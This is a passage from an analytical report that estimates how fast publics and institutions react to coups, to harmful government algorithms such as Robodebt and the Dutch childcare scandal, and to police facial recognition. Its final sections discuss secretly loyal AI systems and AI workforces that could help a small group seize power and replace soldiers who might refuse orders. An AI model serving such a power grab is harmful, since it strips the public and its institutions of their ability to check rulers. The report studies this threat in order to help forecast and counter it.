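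Campaigns also do not need 3.5 percent of the population to win, and most successful ones never reached it. The largest Seoul crowd in December 2024 was about 0.4 percent of South Korea's population by the police estimate, while the Minsk march drew about five times that share and failed. The 3.5 percent figure also does not show that turnout causes victory, since many people may join because a government already looks likely to fall. An analyst should treat a very large turnout as a good sign, but not assume that the public is powerless below 3.5 percent or safe above it.

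### Public resistance to coups

Zunes (2017) studied eight coup attempts that popular resistance defeated and four that it did not. He chose the cases to learn how resistance works, so they cannot be used to estimate how often it succeeds. His ICNC monograph, *Civil Resistance Against Coups*, reports that most of the resistance had little advance planning. It concludes that resisters should refuse to recognise the new rulers and build wide alliances rather than concentrate on defending a particular building. South Korea is a partial exception, since lawmakers had to get into a particular building to vote.

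Where resistance succeeded, it succeeded quickly. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners abandoned their coup after three days, when crowds had surrounded the Russian parliament and elite troops had failed to attack it. In Burkina Faso in September 2015, the presidential guard seized the government, but protesters and trade unions resisted, the regular army marched on the capital, and the president was back in office a week later. Naunihal Singh thinks a coup depends on officers believing that everyone has accepted the new rulers, and public opposition made that harder to believe in both countries.

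In Myanmar, quick and widespread resistance did not reverse a coup. The army seized power on 1 February 2021. Health workers went on strike within two days, large crowds marched within a week, and a general strike on 22 February closed businesses across the country. Hundreds of thousands of state employees eventually stopped work. But most soldiers continued to obey orders, troops shot protesters, and the conflict became a civil war.

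Protests can also help the wrong people into power, so the fall of a leader is not always a victory for the public. Chenoweth and Cebul describe how youth protests against Madagascar's president in 2025 ended in a military coup.

### Choosing a reference case

South Korea is a reasonable guide to a power grab in which a president openly suspends the constitution and relies on human soldiers, but a poor guide to one that uses secretly loyal AI, because the public would not see the act that should prompt it to resist. Israel is a better comparison for a change that is public but hard to understand, though its protesters had well-known experts to explain the plan.

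The analyst should also check how much practice a country's people have at protesting together. South Koreans had held mass protests for months in 2016 and 2017 before another president was removed, and their unions and civic groups could call people out again within hours. In a country without such groups, people may gather just as quickly at first but find it harder to return every week.

Rulers in past cases depended on people who could refuse, and this is where those cases are most likely to mislead. Yoon needed commanders to break down a door, Netanyahu needed reservists, and Zelensky needed foreign money. A ruler whose AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials might ignore crowds as large as the ones these leaders faced.

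The governments that gave way also faced institutions that still worked. South Korea's Assembly voted against the government, as Israel's Supreme Court ruled against its own. The formula for the risk of a power grab includes the public's speed only after institutions have failed to stop the attempt, so Belarus and Myanmar are closer than South Korea to the situation an analyst has to judge. Using South Korea's six hours as the public's reaction time after institutions fail would credit the public with the Assembly's success.

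One day is a reasonable central estimate for how long the first large crowd takes to gather after an open, flagrant seizure of power, with a range from an hour to four days. If the legislature or the courts can still overrule the leader, an even chance of reversal is a defensible starting point, and reversal could take from a few days to three months. If they cannot, a safer estimate is about a one-in-five chance of reversal within a year, and lower still if the ruler no longer needs soldiers who might refuse orders.

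## Reference cases: harmful decisions by government algorithms

England's exam regulator withdrew a grading algorithm four days after it lowered students' results. Australia and the Netherlands each took more than four years to stop wrongly demanding money from people on benefits. These demands did more damage to each victim than the grading algorithm did, but they harmed people one at a time, and most victims did not know how many others there were.

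These cases are a better guide than cases of martial law to a gradual takeover in which a government uses AI to make routine decisions about individuals. In the table, "reversal" means the date when officials or a court ended the practice, even if refunds came years later.

| System | First harm | First public complaint | National attention | Reversal | Time from harm to reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
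| A-level grading (England) | 13 August 2020 | June 2020, before the results | 13 August 2020 | 17 August 2020 | 4 days |
| Child benefit checks (UK) | August 2025 | Mid-October 2025 | Late October 2025 | End of October 2025, in part | About 3 months |
| MiDAS (Michigan) | October 2013 | 2015 | December 2016 | August 2015 | 1 year 11 months |
| Robodebt (Australia) | Mid-2015 | 2016 | December 2016 | November 2019 | About 4 years 4 months |
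| Childcare benefits (Netherlands) | 2013 | August 2017 | 2018 | October 2019 | About 6 years |

The Dutch count starts when the tax office began using risk-scoring software. The office had been making the same harsh demands for repayment since 2004, and counting from that year would give about 15 years.

### How each system produced its errors

England cancelled its 2020 exams because of the pandemic, so teachers gave each student a grade and ranked the students in each subject. For most classes, the regulator, Ofqual, used only the ranking. Its model calculated how many of each grade a school should get, mainly from the school's past results, and assigned them in rank order. An outstanding student at a school with a weak record could therefore get a poor grade. Very small classes kept their teachers' grades, which helped private schools. Schools Week's *A-level results 2020* (2020) reports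 that 39.1 percent of grades were lower than the teachers' grades. YorkMix's *Thousands of A-level results downgraded after exams cancelled* gives the number as about 280,000. Ofqual restored the teachers' grades, but students received no general compensation.

Robodebt compared the earnings people on benefits reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the two did not match, the system could assume that a person had earned the same amount every fortnight. Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in six months of work, then lives on benefits for six months and earns nothing. Averaging turns this into A$1,000 a fortnight all year, so the student seems to have hidden A$13,000. The agency demanded repayment unless people could prove the figure wrong, often with payslips from years before.

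The Department of Social Services' *Closing ‘shameful chapter’* reports that more than 400,000 people received invalid demands. The government refunded over A$700 million and paid A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with MiDAS, a computer system that spread people's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks. MiDAS sent questions to online accounts that many people had stopped checking. If they did not answer, it recorded fraud and added a large fine without staff review. The state later found errors in 93 percent of the roughly 22,000 cases that MiDAS had decided alone. The agency first estimated that it had wronged more than 40,000 people (MIRS, *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement*, 2024). It refunded money to many of them, and about 3,000 also shared a $20 million settlement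 (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024).

The Dutch tax office used software to choose which childcare benefit claims to investigate, and foreign nationality raised a claim's risk score. But much of the harm came from the repayment rules. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not document €100 of her own share of the costs could owe the whole €10,000. Marriages broke up, people lost their homes, and social workers removed over 1,600 children from affected families, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). By October 2024 the government had recognised almost 38,000 victims. It promised each wronged parent at least €30,000, but many were still waiting for effective help that year.

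In the British case, the tax authority, HMRC, used flight records to find parents who were claiming child benefit after moving abroad. The records missed the return of people who flew out of Belfast and came home through Dublin, and they included people who had booked a flight but never boarded it. HMRC stopped payments before asking claimants any questions. Of the 23,794 claimants it suspended, 59 percent turned out to be eligible, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). By April 2026, 51 people had received compensation, an average of about £63 each. HMRC says its staff decided each suspension, so the failure was more in data matching than in automated decision-making.

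### Why England took only four days

English students all got their results on the same morning. Robodebt affected at least as many people, but over four and a half years, at a rate of about 240 a day in a country of 25 million. A journalist who heard from one of them in 2015 had no reason to suspect that hundreds of thousands more would be affected.

Students could also see that something was wrong. Schools could tell them which grades their teachers had submitted, and friends could compare results within minutes. By contrast, Robodebt letters did not make the averaging clear, and some people paid because they assumed the government's figures were right. Some people in Michigan did not learn that the state had accused them of fraud until it seized their tax refunds.

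The students were not to blame for their grades, and their parents were voters in every constituency. In the slow cases, governments used algorithms to accuse poorer people of cheating, which made victims ashamed to speak and politicians reluctant to defend them. Newspapers could also name bright students who had lost university places, but the experiments on identified victims give little reason to think this was the deciding factor.

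Universities were filling their places that week, so a correction in October would have come too late for many students. Ofqual had graded younger students' GCSE exams in a similar way, and those results were due on 20 August. Ministers had to decide before then whether to issue grades produced this way to an even larger group.

Retreating was also easy because the teachers' grades already existed and Scotland had switched to them on 11 August, a week after publishing its own results (Tes, *A-level and GCSE grades U-turn*, 2020). The Australian government had no such substitute for averaging, and dropping the method would have meant investigating or abandoning each debt.

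England's students had all these advantages at once, so we cannot tell from the A-level case alone which mattered most. The International Baccalaureate, an exam taken around the world, is a partial comparison. Its organisers also used a formula that summer and published results on 6 July. Students needed the grades for university and could compare them with their teachers' predictions, and tens of thousands signed petitions. The organisers, who did not depend on any country's voters, took six weeks to raise some of the grades. This suggests that the students' political weight explains a good part of the speed of the response in England.

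The four days are counted from the first harm. Ofqual had announced on 22 May, 87 days before it gave in, that schools' past results would outweigh teachers' grades. In the consultation that spring, 89 percent of respondents had supported the aims of adjusting grades statistically. Ofqual's chair, Taylor, concluded in *Written statement from Chair of Ofqual to the Education Select Committee* that people can easily think a policy fair overall, but that this view changes very quickly when the policy affects individuals. If a power grab becomes irreversible as soon as it does visible harm, a public that reacts only after people are harmed will be too late, however fast it reacts.

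### Who noticed the slow failures

In Michigan, most of the early opposition came from lawyers and their clients. Three men sued the state in 2015, according to Michigan Public's *State says it will pay $20 million to people wrongly accused* (2022), and other claimants brought a federal case. The agency stopped deciding fraud cases automatically in August 2015, more than a year before the national press covered the story. Litigation over compensation lasted until January 2024.

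The Dutch scandal came out partly because one lawyer, Eva González Pérez, kept fighting for her clients and obtained crucial internal documents. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, criticised the treatment of about 300 families. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking questions. In 2018 journalists at RTL Nieuws and *Trouw* brought the case to a wider public (DutchNews, *Renske Leijten*, 2020). The government later said the responsible minister did not understand how serious even those first 300 cases were until May or June 2019. In October 2019 the country's highest administrative court ruled that the law did not require parents to repay everything over a small mistake. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

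Australians noticed sooner. Andrew Wilkie, an independent member of parliament, raised the alarm in 2016 after hearing from distressed constituents (Wilkie, 2023, *Royal Commission blows lid on Robodebt*). Around the start of 2017, volunteers set up a website called Not My Debt, where people could post their stories anonymously. The site let strangers compare their cases, as students in England could do in their classrooms.

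But early attention did not lead to a quick reversal. The Commonwealth Ombudsman began an investigation after social security complaints almost doubled between October and December 2016. In its 2017 report, the Ombudsman criticised the scheme but did not call income averaging unlawful, and the government then used the report to defend the scheme, according to InDaily's *Surge in Centrelink robodebt complaints a ‘red flag’ for watchdog* (2023). A watchdog that finds only part of a problem can therefore lengthen the reversal lag.

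The government also avoided a public defeat in court for years. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish such rulings, and the government neither appealed nor changed the scheme. When a nurse, Madeleine Masterton, went to the Federal Court in 2019, the agency recalculated her debt as zero before a judge could rule on the method. A second woman, Deanna Amato, continued with her own case, so ministers had to defend averaging by her hearing date or give it up. The government conceded that November.

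### The warnings officials had

People in or close to each of these governments saw the danger before most of the public did. Australian government lawyers advised in 2014, before Robodebt began, that averaging did not fit the law. Dutch officials warned in August 2013 that full repayment was a harsh penalty for uninformed parents, according to the Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice*. In 2017, a lawyer at the Dutch tax office advised it to compensate the first families.

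In England, the education department knew from March 2020 that no grading model could be completely fair to everyone, according to its statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025). MacNamara (2020) listed further warnings in *Exam results 2020*, a note to the prime minister a week after the reversal. The head of a group of schools wrote to officials on 24 June and met the education secretary on 15 July. On 31 July, an exam researcher estimated that the model would disadvantage between 400 and 4,000 outstanding students. Officials decided to leave those students to the appeals process.

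HMRC had less reason to be surprised, because it had run a pilot in 2024. Experienced staff in the pilot first checked for evidence that claimants still had jobs in Britain. HMRC dropped this check for the full launch because it had only temporary staff available and thought the work was too difficult for them. It internally assessed the risk of wrongly stopping payments as "remote", according to The Detail's *Around 90% of NI parents were wrongly targeted*.

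Forecasters should therefore not assume that a warning inside the government starts the public's reaction. Such warnings did not prevent the harm in any of these cases, but lawyers and inquiries could later use them to show that officials had known.

### A reversal without mass protest

Dutch campaigners defeated another system, SyRI, without waiting for a scandal. SyRI combined government data, such as work, benefits and tax records, to flag people who might be committing fraud. The authorities had used it since 2014 and aimed it at low-income neighbourhoods, according to Human Rights Pulse's *Dutch court finds SyRI algorithm violates human rights norms in landmark case*. A coalition of civil rights groups, a trade union and two well-known authors sued in 2018. On 5 February 2020 the court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life (The Hague District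 Court, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020).

The state's refusal to reveal how SyRI's risk model worked hurt its case, because the judges held that the law gave people too little means of checking what the state was doing with their data. The same secrecy would have made an ordinary person's complaint very hard to prove, but the campaigners did not have to find anyone SyRI had wrongly accused.

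The reversal came nearly six years after the system started but only about two years after the lawsuit, similar to the time the courts and Congress took to act after Snowden's disclosures. Rotterdam and several other cities had already stopped using SyRI in 2019 under pressure from the case, according to Privacy First, one of the groups that sued. The government did not appeal, but in 2024 parliament passed a broader law on sharing data between public bodies and companies, which opponents nicknamed "Super SyRI".

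Litigation can work early in a gradual takeover, while judges are still independent and the government still obeys them. It also needs a law or an official programme to challenge, and a secretly loyal AI system would give campaigners neither.

### Have reactions become faster?

The three systems that began by 2015 lasted between two and six years, while the two since 2020 lasted four days and about three months. Problems in a New Zealand case from 2026 also came to light fairly quickly. A law requiring partly automated yearly checks on certain benefits took effect on 2 March. By mid-August, the press was reporting that thousands of pensioners and veterans had missed their winter energy payments. According to News Wire's *Ministers told Parliament no benefits were cut* (2026), the ministry admitted on 28 August that it had also wrongly suspended some benefits, days after the prime minister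 told Parliament that this had not happened. A backlog of paperwork caused the suspensions, so software was at most part of the problem.

This is weak evidence of a trend because, as with secret surveillance programmes, the slowest recent cases cannot be in the table yet. The British figure also depends on the starting date. HMRC's pilot, which began in March 2024, suspended payments to 3,656 people, including about 1,400 whom it did not find ineligible. The reversal took about 19 months if counted from the start of the pilot.

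It is fairer to count from when each system began to affect large numbers of people. Robodebt grew from a limited trial to more than 20,000 letters a week in the last months of 2016, and was a national story within about three months. HMRC opened only about 2,000 cases in its first seven weeks, and never took more than 141 calls about them in a week. It sped up in mid-September 2025, and by mid-October it was opening over 4,500 cases and taking more than 2,100 calls a week. By then, The Detail's *HMRC crackdown wrongly targets Northern Irish families using Dublin Airport* (2025) had made the problem public. The public therefore noticed the HMRC problem in about one month, compared with about three for Robodebt, but the difference could easily be chance.

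The two governments differed much more in what they did next. Australia defended Robodebt for almost three years after it became a national story, but HMRC stopped opening new cases within about two weeks. The recent Post Office scandal, in which faulty accounting software led to the conviction of hundreds of innocent people, may have made British officials quicker to apologise. HMRC also had less to lose, because it could correct its checks and keep the programme, from which it expected to save £366 million over five years. It restarted the programme in March 2026 and now gives parents a month to reply before it stops any payment. Australia could not have fixed Robodebt by improving its letters, because averaging itself was unlawful.

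Publics have probably not become much quicker at forcing a government to give up something it values. A short reversal lag in a recent case may only mean that the government gave up very little.

### Using these cases in a forecast

Suppose a ruling group uses AI to refuse permits, benefits and public jobs to its opponents. If it refuses thousands of people on one day, and they can compare their letters, the A-level and child benefit cases suggest that the public would take between a week and three months to react. If it refuses a few hundred people a day across the country and accuses each of them of fraud, two to six years is a more realistic estimate. If the group became entrenched 18 months after the first refusals, only two of the five publics in the table would have reacted in time.

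Even these figures are too optimistic for a government that harms its opponents on purpose. The table leaves out systems that were never reversed, and all five governments in it could say they had made a mistake. A government that intends the harm has no reason to correct it, and it can choose the slow method. A few hundred cases a week drew little notice in HMRC's first seven weeks.

Opponents can remove some of that advantage by collecting scattered cases, as the Australian volunteers did. A legislature could do so more reliably by requiring every agency to publish monthly figures on how many people its automated systems have penalised and how many of them won on appeal. Lawyers and journalists could then spot an unusual rise without waiting for enough victims to find one another.

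## Reference cases: campaigns against police facial recognition

In 2019 San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition less than four months after a city legislator proposed the ban. Campaigners in Britain and the European Union took between two and just over four years to win narrower limits. Unlike the victims of Robodebt, most of these campaigners acted before the technology had harmed many people. But police often kept using facial recognition after a ban, for example through a neighbouring force or a private group, so the date of a ban may not mark the end of the practice.

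### Searching with a photograph and scanning a crowd

Police usually search a database with a photograph of a crime suspect, which software compares with pictures of many known people. In live facial recognition, cameras capture the face of everyone who walks past, software compares each face with a watchlist, and officers get an alert within seconds if one seems to match. A live system checks thousands of people whom nobody suspects of anything, so even very accurate software can produce many false alerts. Suppose cameras scan 100,000 people, of whom 10 are on the watchlist. If the software recognises 8 of the 10 and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others, police get 18 alerts, and 10 of them are wrong.

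### From first use to legal limit

| Place | Early police use | Organised opposition | Legal limit | Time from opposition to limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Tests that ended in 2017 | January 2019 | Ban on use by city agencies, May 2019 | 3½ months |
| South Wales | Trials from June 2017 | June 2018 | Court ruling against the police, August 2020 | 2 years 2 months |
| European Union | Trial in Berlin from August 2017 | November 2020 | Ban with exceptions, in effect from February 2025 | 4 years 3 months |

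Aaron Peskin, one of San Francisco's 11 supervisors, proposed the ban on 29 January 2019 with support from the ACLU and local groups. The supervisors passed it on 14 May by 8 votes to 1. Campaigners needed only six votes. The police also had little to lose, since they said they had stopped testing the technology two years earlier.

South Wales Police used live facial recognition at the Champions League football final in Cardiff in June 2017. The system produced 2,470 alerts, and 2,297 of them were wrong. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, believed the cameras had scanned him while he was Christmas shopping and again at a peaceful protest. He sued with the help of Liberty, a civil liberties group. The High Court ruled against him in 2019, but the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour on 11 August 2020. It found that the rules gave officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and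 where to use the cameras, and that the force had done too little to check whether the software was biased by race or sex.

The judges did not rule that live facial recognition was always unlawful, so the force could write better rules and resume using it, which it did in 2022.

In the European Union, a coalition of civil rights groups launched the Reclaim Your Face campaign in November 2020. Its official petition collected only about 80,000 of the million signatures it needed, but the coalition also lobbied the people writing the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The European Parliament voted in June 2023 for a complete ban on live facial recognition in public places. National governments insisted on exceptions, and the final law lets police use the technology to look for missing people and victims of trafficking, to prevent an imminent attack, and to find suspects in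 serious crimes. A court or independent authority must normally approve each use.

The coalition cannot take all the credit, because the European Commission had considered a temporary ban months before the campaign began. But the campaign, like the Dutch lawsuit against SyRI, had some effect without many people taking part.

The number of people to persuade explains some of the difference in speed. The AI Act needed a majority in the Parliament and the agreement of most national governments, while Bridges had to convince only three appeal judges. His case still took more than two years because courts set their own timetable and the police defended the programme.

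### What happened after the limits

Some American legislatures soon dropped their bans. Virginia banned most local police use of facial recognition in 2021 and allowed it again, with conditions, in 2022. Baltimore let its ban expire at the end of that year. Rees describes New Orleans as the latest place to replace a blanket ban with rules in *Facial recognition ban reversed by New Orleans City Council*.

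Many limits on live facial recognition survived. According to an industry group cited in The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025), four states and at least 19 cities in nine other states explicitly bar their police from using it. But the newspaper found that officers in San Francisco and Austin had got round broader bans by covertly asking police in neighbouring towns to run searches for them.

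In March 2025, six weeks after the EU's ban took effect, Hungary's parliament passed a law that let police prohibit the Budapest Pride march and use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Organisers estimated that more than 100,000 people marched anyway. The ban may give people little protection from their own government, because its enforcement depends partly on national authorities.

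British police have greatly expanded their use of facial recognition since the Bridges ruling. Police in England and Wales scanned nearly 4.7 million faces with live cameras in 2024, more than twice as many as in 2023. The government has since paid to triple the number of camera vans, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

Britain still has no law written specifically for the technology. The government consulted the public between December 2025 and February 2026, and published its plans on 4 November. Under these, police could use live facial recognition only if they believed that wanted people might be in the area, and a new watchdog could ask a court to stop forces that broke the rules. The government also promised independent testing for bias and a separate code for shops and other businesses.

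EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the proposed rules on police facial recognition would form part of a Police Reform Bill for England and Wales. The commissioner who oversees police use of biometrics supports the plan but wants Parliament to define the safeguards. In TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*, civil liberties groups call the technology intrusive and indiscriminate.

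If Parliament passes the bill, Britain will have taken at least nine years from the first South Wales trial to pass a law specifically on police facial recognition. Like the Investigatory Powers Act, that law would authorise the practice with safeguards rather than end it.

### New Orleans before the disclosure

The New Orleans city council voted 6 to 1 in December 2020 to ban police facial recognition. A local campaign group, Eye on Surveillance, had drafted the original proposal with council member Jason Williams. The month before the vote, reporters revealed that police had been getting facial recognition searches from the FBI and the state police, although the city had for years denied using the technology. According to The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing* (2020), the city could still use evidence from facial recognition if no city official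 had asked for it or known about it.

The ban lasted 19 months. It had needed only a few council votes to pass, so it was easy to undo. An election replaced five of the seven council members, violent crime rose, and the mayor's staff wrote an ordinance to loosen the rules. On 21 July 2022 the council voted 4 to 2 to allow facial recognition again, the security magazine SDM reported.

Under the new rules, police could use facial recognition to search for a particular suspect in a violent crime but not for general surveillance. They had to send a still image to a state centre, which returned a match only if two trained examiners agreed. Investigators complained that this was slow, and by 2025 the city had recorded only one arrest that facial recognition had helped bring about.

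A faster method was already available through Project NOLA, a non-profit that Bryan Lagarde, a former police officer, had founded in 2009. It had access to about 5,000 cameras, mostly on private homes and businesses. By early 2023 Lagarde had begun adding cameras that could recognise faces from about 700 feet away, funded by a local woman's bequest. When one of about 200 such cameras matched a passer-by to Lagarde's list of wanted people, an app sent the person's name and location to officers' phones.

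Project NOLA, which had no contract with the city and received no money from it, says its cameras contributed to at least 34 arrests. The police included none of these cases in their required reports to the council. In most of the arrests for which The Washington Post obtained detailed records, officers did not mention facial recognition.

### New Orleans after the disclosure

The Washington Post began asking for records in February 2025. On 8 April the police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, told Lagarde to turn off the alerts until she was sure they were legal. The newspaper published its investigation on 19 May, more than two years after the alerts began. Kirkpatrick said she acted because a police captain had identified a possible problem, but the reporters' requests may have helped prompt the review. If so, the investigation changed police practice about six weeks before the public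 could read it.

Some officials then tried to make the alerts legal. *New Orleans May Hand Its Police Live Facial Recognition Tech* (French, 2025) reports that a proposed ordinance would have allowed live facial recognition for missing people and for 49 crimes, from murder to purse snatching. The ordinance would also have barred police from using the data for immigration enforcement. Opponents replied that a new state law made it a crime for local officials to refuse requests from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants. In *Project Dystopia* (Agaro, 2025), the Electronic Privacy Information Center urged the council to restore the full ban instead.

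The council postponed its vote several times, and one of the sponsors withdrew the ordinance in August 2025. A spokesperson for his mayoral campaign said it needed more study, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025). Within about three months of the disclosure, campaigners had helped stop the city from legalising live facial recognition, but they did not win a clearer ban, so the 2022 rules stayed in place.

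The announced pause was also narrower than it seemed. Project NOLA's own staff still received the alerts, and Lagarde said they passed suspects' locations to police by phone, text and email. State police and several federal agencies continued to receive the automatic alerts. In December 2025 Lagarde said he still sent city police "unsolicited" tips about people they were looking for, according to Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025).

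In April 2026 the ACLU concluded that police were still using the system. *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026) is based on emails that the privacy researcher Matthew Wollenweber obtained through records requests. They show that in November 2025, seven months into the pause, officers were still sending Lagarde photographs of suspects they wanted found. Wollenweber received no later records, so the ACLU's conclusion that the practice continued after that is an inference. He also complained about the officers involved, but the police department dismissed his complaints, saying that such requests were not a "use" of facial recognition.

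The automatic alerts to city police probably stayed off, while officers continued to get facial recognition searches on request. One of the emails, in which Lagarde told a detective on 5 November that he had reactivated her account, could be read to mean that the alerts were back. But Biometric Update's *Project NOLA reopens network to New Orleans Police, LFR alerts still suspended* explains that he had restored officers' remote access to the cameras, after cutting it off in September over a separate dispute about a television programme.

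Whether a reversal has happened depends on how an analyst defines the threat. If the threat is instant automatic tracking by city police, the pause was a real change, and the analyst could date the reversal to April 2025, when Kirkpatrick ordered it. If the threat is the ability to find almost anyone in the city centre, there was no reversal, because that ability still existed and the city had no control over the list of people to find.

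New Orleans officials were firmer in September 2026, when the city refused to take part in a $300 million federal grant programme for high-tech policing (Ludwig, 2026, *Trump Wants “Model Cities” With High-Tech Police. New Orleans Just Said “No”*).

### Mobile Fortify

City bans do not bind federal agencies. Officers from ICE and Customs and Border Protection can use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to photograph a person's face and search for it among more than 200 million images in government databases. Unlike with live facial recognition, an officer chooses each person to scan, but both technologies let the government identify strangers on the street.

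A government privacy document for the app dates from February 2025, and officers began using the app around June. The news site 404 Media revealed the app on 26 June from a leaked email, according to a timeline by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. This was a few weeks after launch and about five months after the privacy document. According to that document, people cannot refuse a scan, and the government keeps their photographs for 15 years, even if they are American citizens.

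Early disclosure did not slow the app's spread. Officers had used it more than 100,000 times by January 2026, about seven months after launch, and more than 200,000 times by early June. An ICE official gave the second figure at a conference, according to attendees who spoke to 404 Media. If both figures are roughly right, officers used the app more often between January and June than they had before.

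The government also planned to give similar powers to local police. In November 2025, 404 Media reported on an app for local officers who help enforce immigration law, and the app soon disappeared from Google's app store. In June 2026, 404 Media's *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (2026) revealed a fuller plan. More than 1,200 police agencies could receive an app that searches over 250 million records and tells the officer whether to let a person go or contact ICE. The plan gives a launch date of 24 September 2025, but it is unclear how many local officers have used the app.

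Nine Democratic senators asked ICE in September 2025 to stop using Mobile Fortify. Six Democratic lawmakers later proposed a bill to restrict the app and abolish the local version. Illinois and Chicago sued in January 2026, arguing that the government had taken a tool meant for border crossings and used it on city streets, as Biometric Update reports. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law has sued separately for records about the app. A year after the disclosure, officers were still using it.

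In October 2026 a federal judge barred immigration agents in and around Los Angeles from stopping people because they look Latino. Agents there must have reasonable suspicion that a person has broken immigration law before detaining them (Matthews, 2026, *Judge blocks ICE racial profiling stops in California*). The government has appealed. If the order stands, agents may have fewer opportunities to scan people, but it does not restrict facial recognition itself.

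Many Americans also protested in the streets, though mostly against the immigration raids themselves. In Minneapolis, for example, large crowds marched in January 2026 after federal agents had shot dead two residents. The app gave people one more reason to object to ICE.

Facial recognition may also have made protest riskier. In June 2026 the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Congress that his department had used it on protesters. The department had found that some people at a New Jersey protest had also attended protests in Oregon, as Michigan Public's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (2026) reports.

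### Why many people support police use

Campaigners have lacked the support of a clear majority. In a Pew Research Center survey in November 2021, 46 percent of Americans thought widespread police use of facial recognition would be good for society, 27 percent thought it would be bad, and 27 percent were unsure. Yet 69 percent thought it would probably let police track everyone's location at all times. Many people evidently expected such tracking and still did not oppose the technology.

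The British public also favours police use of facial recognition, with conditions. A 2019 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, found that 70 percent of people accepted its use in criminal investigations, but 55 percent wanted the government to restrict police use. The Home Office reports that its recent consultation also found both strong support and demand for safeguards.

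Supporters argue that the technology finds dangerous people whom officers would miss. After ten inmates escaped from a New Orleans jail in May 2025, Project NOLA's cameras found two of them within ten minutes of receiving their details, according to Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI* (2025). Police arrested one. The owner of a French Quarter bar with one of the cameras told Michigan Public that he and his staff felt safer.

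In Croydon, in south London, police tested fixed live facial recognition cameras between October 2025 and March 2026 and made 173 arrests, including people wanted for rape and kidnapping. The Home Office says crime in the area was 10.5 percent lower than a year earlier. The cameras may not have caused the fall, since crime may also have fallen in places without them. The arrests are stronger evidence that the cameras helped, but a fair test would have to estimate how many of those people the police would soon have caught anyway.

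Opponents mainly object to what a government could later do with the same cameras. They also point to mistakes. According to The Washington Post, facial recognition has led police to arrest at least eight innocent Americans. London's authorities say live facial recognition has never led to a false arrest there, so supporters can argue that careful rules prevent such errors. Better accuracy would not answer the fear of political misuse, because accurate software would also help a government track its critics.

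### What the campaigns achieved

Fear of public opposition probably slowed the spread of live facial recognition in the United States. According to Stanley, Chicago and Detroit bought similar technology, realised how unpopular it would be, and never turned it on. Before the New Orleans disclosure, the ACLU knew of only three small American jurisdictions that had installed such cameras, and two quickly backed down. Police in Britain, where no legislature had banned live use, scanned millions of faces a year. This comparison is only suggestive, because the countries differ in other ways, including how their police are organised.

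Campaigns have not clearly reduced the overall use of facial recognition. Nobody publishes a total count of searches in the United States, and police often leave them out of their reports. A lot of use can fall outside local bans, as with the 200,000 uses of ICE's Mobile Fortify app. Some of that use would have happened without any bans, since ICE did not build the app to get round city councils. Searches by neighbouring forces are better evidence that a ban moved facial recognition elsewhere.

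In New Orleans, privately run cameras gave police a way round rules they found too slow. Williams, who sponsored the 2020 ban and had become the city's chief prosecutor by 2025, compared a tip from Lagarde to a call from a neighbour who sees a crime through her window. Unlike a neighbour, the camera network watches 200 streets at once and keeps a searchable record of everyone who passed in the last 30 days.

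The AI Act and the state laws against live use will probably last longest, because changing them takes more votes than changing a city ordinance. They also leave the most room for exceptions. A campaign may have to choose between a strict local rule that it can win in months and a weaker national one that takes years but is harder to repeal.

### Using these cases in a forecast

Successful campaigns probably take four months to a year to get from organised opposition to a formal limit when one city council can stop the measure. They probably take two to four years when the case has to go through the courts or a national legislature.

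The analyst should then estimate the chance that a formal limit ends the practice. Police in San Francisco and New Orleans found ways round their limits, and police in South Wales resumed live scanning after about two years. One in three is a defensible starting point, though it rests more on judgement than on data. At that rate, a campaign with a 60 percent chance of winning a limit before a power grab becomes entrenched has only a 20 percent chance of stopping the practice in time.

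That estimate should be higher if the law covers everyone who could supply the same capability. For example, a rule that stops a ministry from owning a secretly loyal AI system would do little if a friendly company could run the system and send the ministry its results. The rule would need to forbid officials from using those results, whoever produced them, and give an independent body access to the records needed to check whether officials had obeyed.

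## Adjusting the estimate for what AI changes

Past reaction times probably make an AI-enabled power grab look easier to stop than it would be. AI may not slow the public's reaction much, but it could let a small group entrench itself sooner and let rulers do without the people whose refusal to cooperate has stopped earlier attempts. AI may also help journalists and protesters, so an analyst should adjust each interval separately rather than apply one penalty for AI.

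### Why the public might be too slow

In her 80,000 Hours interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Rose Hadshar gave several reasons why the majority might fail to prevent a handful of people from holding all political power, even though almost nobody would want this.

The first change is speed. Courts, legislatures and newspapers developed over centuries to check people who work at human speed, and a large AI workforce could carry out a plan before these institutions respond. The public would have less time to stop the plan but would react no faster. Suppose the public needs 24 months to react, and the plotters would normally entrench themselves by month 30. If AI lets them work three times as fast, they entrench themselves by month 10 and the public loses. Even if AI also halved the public's reaction time to 12 months, the public would be two months late.

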